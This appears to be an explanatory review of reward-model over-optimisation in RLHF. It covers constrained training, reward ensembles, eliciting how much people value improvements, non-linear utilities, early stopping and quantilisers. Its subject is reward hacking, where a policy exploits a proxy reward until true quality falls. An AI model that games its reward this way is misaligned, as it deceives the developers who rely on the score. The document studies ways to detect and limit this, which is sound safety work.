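The training procedure in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* guarantees, under certain assumptions, that the average of all the policies it passes through approaches the solution, but the final policy may still be far from it. In one run that continued well beyond the usual length, the METEOR score fell below its threshold and the evaluation score fell with it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)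 develops a constrained method with a convergence guarantee for the final policy. This guarantee helps a model reach given thresholds, but designers still have to choose those thresholds.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the constrained method to a learned reward model, using a gold model to locate the proxy point. It uses the lowest of several estimates, which suggests that the proxy point varied between runs. The experiment has only one reward model, so it doesn't test the effect of correlation between reward models.

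Differences between reward models' scores can be a sign of over-optimisation, even when there is no true score to check against. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised cautiously where their scores differed, for example by using the lowest score. With PPO, this always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. But reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and the over-optimisation is then hard to detect because their scores agree.

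### What people's comparisons reveal about marginal gains

The human comparisons that train reward models show which of two responses is better but not by how much, so designers can't learn the curves from them and have to search for each proxy point. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that preferences alone identify a utility function only up to a non-decreasing transformation, so people who value a single quantity as x, √x or ln(1 + x) give identical answers.

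We can learn more from comparisons that trade one objective against another. Suppose two objectives have the same value curve, their values add up, and a person has one unit of the first and nine of the second. We ask how many units of the second the person would need for an equally good outcome if they had four units of the first. The answer is 6 if returns are constant, 4 if value is the square root of the amount, and 3 if it is ln(1 + amount). A series of ordinary comparisons could narrow down this number.

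Choices between gambles also reveal the curve. We could ask people what guaranteed amount they would value as much as a coin toss between ten units and nothing. The answer is 5 if returns are constant, 2.5 if value follows the square root of the amount, and 2.3 if it follows ln(1 + amount). The last two are so close that designers could tell them apart only if people answered very consistently.

Language-model datasets, by contrast, usually have one comparison for each pair of responses, and the two responses may differ in many respects. The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another from how often they choose it.

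Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how often people choose one response over another is a poor guide to how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error, and about as many would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second improvement matters far more.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always select the model its developer would prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a style prompt. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, even though one of them would prefer the other model. The comparisons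 leave out how much each developer values one prompt relative to the other. Comparing whole models would capture this, but Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide between two models.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people, who said that the question added only about 6–10% to the time for each pair. The payments were hypothetical. To measure diminishing returns in responses, the method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person.

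They used the answers to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard DPO learns only which response people preferred, while their version is trained to match the size of the payment. The first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so people could judge the models as a whole.

| Test | Standard DPO | DPO with payments |
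|---|---|---|
| Chose the model people preferred, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same test, 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gave the preferred response, real training | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same measure, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same measure, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The last three rows come from full training runs with the payment data. The new method was right about equally often overall, but more often where people would have paid more and less often on style. In a simulation, its average true reward was 50% higher than standard DPO's. But the labels there were exact differences in the true reward, and real people's answers would be noisier.

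A payment measures the gain from one improvement at one level of quality, which is close to the marginal gain Armstrong's agent would need. But people can only price the responses they see. If training later produces responses ten times as long as any in the dataset, the payments don't directly show what the extra length is worth.

### Learning curved utilities over several objectives

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies data in which people rate several aspects of an item and also give an overall score. For example, a reviewer rates a scientific paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then recommends whether to accept it. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum to such data. But Kitch and Shah cite Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

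A weighted sum assumes that people trade one criterion against another at the same rate at every level. If a paper rated 1 and 2 on two criteria beats one rated 2 and 1, the second criterion must have more weight, so a paper rated 2 and 3 must also beat one rated 3 and 2, though real reviewers may prefer the latter. Giving each criterion its own curve, with diminishing returns where needed, relaxes this restriction. But Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, even separate curves combined with products of the criteria leave an error within a constant factor of that of random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary preferences are this hard to model.

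Their own method assumes only that a higher rating never lowers the overall score. It finds the function that best fits the data, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum, and sets the penalty by testing on held-out data. In simulations, it matched linear regression when the true preferences were linear. It did much better than linear regression when the true score was the minimum of the criteria or a product of their powers, both of which make the criteria complementary.

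On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method reduced an estimate of the avoidable error by up to 69% compared with linear regression. The improvement was modest relative to the noise in people's ratings, so the method would help more in understanding preferences than in predicting individual scores. The ratings also have a fixed top score, whereas optimisation can push some proxies up indefinitely. For those proxies, knowing that a higher value is never worse doesn't tell designers how quickly the gains shrink.

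Flexible methods need much more data as the number of objectives grows. Three criteria with four possible ratings each have 64 combinations, but ten criteria have over a million. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that if two utility functions can take any form that never falls as an objective rises, the number of bits of information needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The paper therefore uses only linear utilities, which are easier to learn but have no diminishing returns. The proof covers exact solutions in the worst case, so approximate methods or smoother utilities may need less information.

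*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes a similar compromise. It can learn either a linear utility over several objectives or a curved utility over one. For the curved case, designers must first choose a range and divide it into segments. The method then treats utility as a straight line within each segment and uses people's choices to narrow down how much utility rises over it.

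Learning several utilities at once from comparisons adds a computational problem. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that, under its model of conflicting preferences, the standard measure of fit can't be convex when there are two or more objectives. A training algorithm may therefore settle on utilities that fit the comparisons better than any similar set but worse than some very different set.

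A possible compromise is to give each objective its own concave curve and add the curves together. This allows for diminishing returns, and ten curves with five segments each require only 50 numbers. But the sum can't represent objectives that make each other more valuable, and it still requires a guess about what happens beyond the last segment of each curve.

### Updating the proxy or stopping early

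Designers can also check rewards along the way instead of predicting the whole curve. If the robot with 99% confidence could observe what its turns were worth, it could stay on the left until a check showed that the right square had become better. If it checks after 1, 2, 4, 8 turns and so on, it stays less than twice as long as it should, whatever the curve. This takes eight checks if rewards fall as 1/n, 15 if they fall as 1/√n, and 143 for Armstrong's curve.

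Updating the list of objectives according to their current sensitivities works in the same way, because people need to know only which objective matters most now. They still have to estimate how long that ranking will hold, and any damage before the next check has to be small or reversible. Automatic updates don't necessarily identify which objective matters most. Yuan and colleagues' method and DRBO, an earlier method they describe, adjust weights according to the rewards' levels or recent changes, which don't measure how much people value a further increase.

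Early stopping requires a measurement of true performance that is accurate enough to detect a decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators for halting training before performance collapses. A decline is hard to detect near the peak, though. On one of the illustrative best-of-n curves used earlier, the gold score peaks at 2.5 at a KL divergence of 25 and is still 2.4 at a divergence of 36. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, designers would need about 800 ratings at each point for the difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

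The delay would do little damage in this case, since performance has fallen by only 4%. It could do much more if the harm is rare and severe, because 800 ratings may not include a single instance. Early stopping is also harder with several rewards. As Moskovitz and colleagues point out, each reward stops being a good proxy at a different value, so a single stopping time may be too late for one reward and too early for another.

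### Limiting optimisation with quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantilisers limit optimisation in advance. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, with each action's chance proportional to its original probability.

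The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base actions cause an average hidden harm of h, the quantiliser causes at most h/q on average. With q at 1%, the average harm can't increase by more than a factor of 100, however wrong the proxy is. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that the quantiliser achieves the highest proxy score of any policy with this limit on how much likelier an action can become.

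Using this guarantee requires an estimate of h, but not knowledge of where the proxy goes wrong or how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the proxy value of each action is its rank in the base distribution, from 0 to 1, and true utility is this value minus the hidden harm. The top fraction q has an average proxy value of 1 − q/2, so the quantiliser's average true utility is at least 1 − q/2 − h/q. This bound is highest at q = √(2h), if h is at most 0.5.

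| Average harm of a base action | Best q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the agent does best by imitating the base distribution without optimising. If the designers believe the first row but the second is correct, they choose a q of 2% and their guarantee falls from 0.80 to −0.01. The harm may be difficult to estimate because it consists of whatever the proxy leaves out. If disasters are rare, people might have to watch a very large number of base actions before seeing one.

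The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. An agent that applies a q of 10% separately to each of ten actions could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the limit once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then needs a base distribution over plans.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model training. It scores each response by its rank among the original model's responses to the same prompt, and trains with a KL penalty of weight β. With β at 0.01, training makes only the top 5% of responses more likely, and with β at 0.001, only the top 1%. The best policy under this penalty makes no response more than about 1/β times as likely as under the original model, so the bound on hidden harm also applies, with β in place of q.

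Designers therefore still have to choose a threshold that limits optimisation, but they need only this one number instead of a curve for every objective. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilising agents whose observed reward may be wrong, also assumes the threshold is given. It leaves open when an agent could learn the right threshold from its own experience.
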